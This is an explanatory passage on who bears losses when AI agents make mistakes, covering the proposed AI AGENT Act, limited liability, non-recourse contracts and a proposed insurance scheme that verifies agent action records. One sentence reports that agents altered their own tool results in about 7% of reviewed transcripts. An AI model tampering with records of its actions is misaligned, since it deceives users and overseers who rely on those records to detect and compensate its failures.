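The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a bill in the United States Senate, would give some agents a legal status but would not settle who pays for their mistakes. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the Senate's official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). It had apparently moved no further by early December.

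The bill defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has authorized to act for them in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. Large online platforms would have to give these agents access on the same terms as their users. In return, companies that provide agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, follow users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep real-time records of what the agents do. Users couldn't waive these duties.

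Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the bill doesn't address when an agent can legally bind its user, or how users, sellers, platforms and providers should divide the loss when an agent acts without authorization. An agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" could book a far more expensive room than the user had in mind. The duty to follow instructions might help that user argue that the provider was at fault, but the hotel would still expect payment. The bill applies to large platforms, so a small supplier that takes orders on its own website could probably ignore it.

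### Limiting what creditors can claim

If the law is uncertain about who pays, the owner can try to limit how much anyone could collect. The simplest way is to run the shop through a separate company with limited liability. Suppose the owner puts $10,000 into the company, and its agent signs the fifty one-year contracts from the earlier example, leaving $110,000 unpaid. The company owes that money, but its creditors generally can't take the owner's savings. This protection applies even if the agent exceeded its limits or someone misjudged the costs.

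The protection has several gaps:

- Banks and landlords often require the owner of a small company to guarantee its debts personally.
- The agent has to sign in the company's name. If it uses the owner's personal account, the seller may have a claim against the owner.
- Courts can hold owners liable if they mix their own money with the company's or use the company to cheat creditors.
- If the owner takes profits out while the company can't pay its debts, creditors may be able to get that money back. The weekly transfers that protect profits from a reckless agent therefore work only while the company is solvent.

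A contract can also limit the creditor's claim to a named asset or sum, with no recourse to the owner. The ether loans in the looping example worked this way. A software contract could limit the seller's claim to a $400 deposit. This needs no separate company, but every seller has to agree to it. If one customer in twenty defaults on a $2,400 contract and pays only the deposit, the seller loses an average of up to $100 per contract and may raise its price by about 4%.

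### Insurance that pays when an agent breaks a promise

Hua and colleagues proposed another approach in October 2026, in which the company that provides the agent sets money aside for its failures:

1. The provider writes a promise as a rule that software can check, such as "no payment above $200". It fixes a payout for each violation and deposits a reserve with a smart contract.
2. Software records each action the agent takes and sends the user a signed code that would reveal any later change to the record.
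3. A user who finds a violation files a claim and posts a bond, which the user loses if the claim fails.
4. An independent verifier checks the record against the rule. If the agent broke the promise, the smart contract pays the user. The user also wins if the provider doesn't produce a matching record within three days.

The signed codes are necessary because the provider keeps the full record and would have to pay if the claim succeeded. Agents may also tamper with records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of an attack by OpenAI agents, which found that agents had altered the results of their own tools in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

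In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. This rose to 79.8% when the agents' software recorded users' permissions and other relevant details in a fixed format, while the false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. Payment limits should be among the easier promises to check, and much easier than a promise not to buy anything unsuitable, because an amount is either above $200 or not.

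The payout is a fixed sum and may not match the loss. In one of the proposal's examples, a provider deposits 1 ether and promises 0.1 ether per violation, enough for ten payouts. If a faulty update makes the agent overspend for a thousand users in one night, the first ten get paid and the others wait until the provider adds money, which it may never do. An ordinary insurer would spread its risk over many providers, but agents that run on the same model could still fail at the same time.

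The system also assumes that the provider installs the recording software correctly, and it doesn't cover an agent that delegates to another agent without that software, so the shop's owner would have to require the software for every sub-agent. Still, the proposal improves on a liability cap in the provider's terms, because the money is already set aside and the provider doesn't judge the claim.

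### Somebody still bears the loss

Limited liability and contracts without recourse move the $110,000 from the owner to the sellers without reducing it. The sellers may then be unable to pay their own suppliers, as happens along a chain of creditors.

They can also make the total loss larger, because the owner has less reason to supervise the agent. Suppose the company has $10,000 and its agent considers a deal with an even chance of gaining $50,000 or losing $100,000. On average, the deal loses $25,000. But the owner would gain $50,000 or lose only $10,000, an average gain of $20,000, while the creditors would lose an average of $45,000. An owner who cared only about money would let the agent go ahead.

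The usual defense of limited liability is that creditors can protect themselves by asking for payment in advance, charging more or refusing to deal with a new company. This is reasonable for a large software firm that knows its customer. It's a weak defense for a small mug maker who ships on credit and doesn't know that an AI agent placed the order for a company with $300 left. It doesn't apply to someone injured by a faulty product the agent chose to sell, because that person never agreed to deal with the company.

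Insurance avoids part of this problem because the provider supplies new money instead of leaving the seller with the loss. But the October proposal pays the user. Unless the policy names the seller or the user passes the money on, the user could collect for its agent's mistake and still leave the mug maker unpaid.
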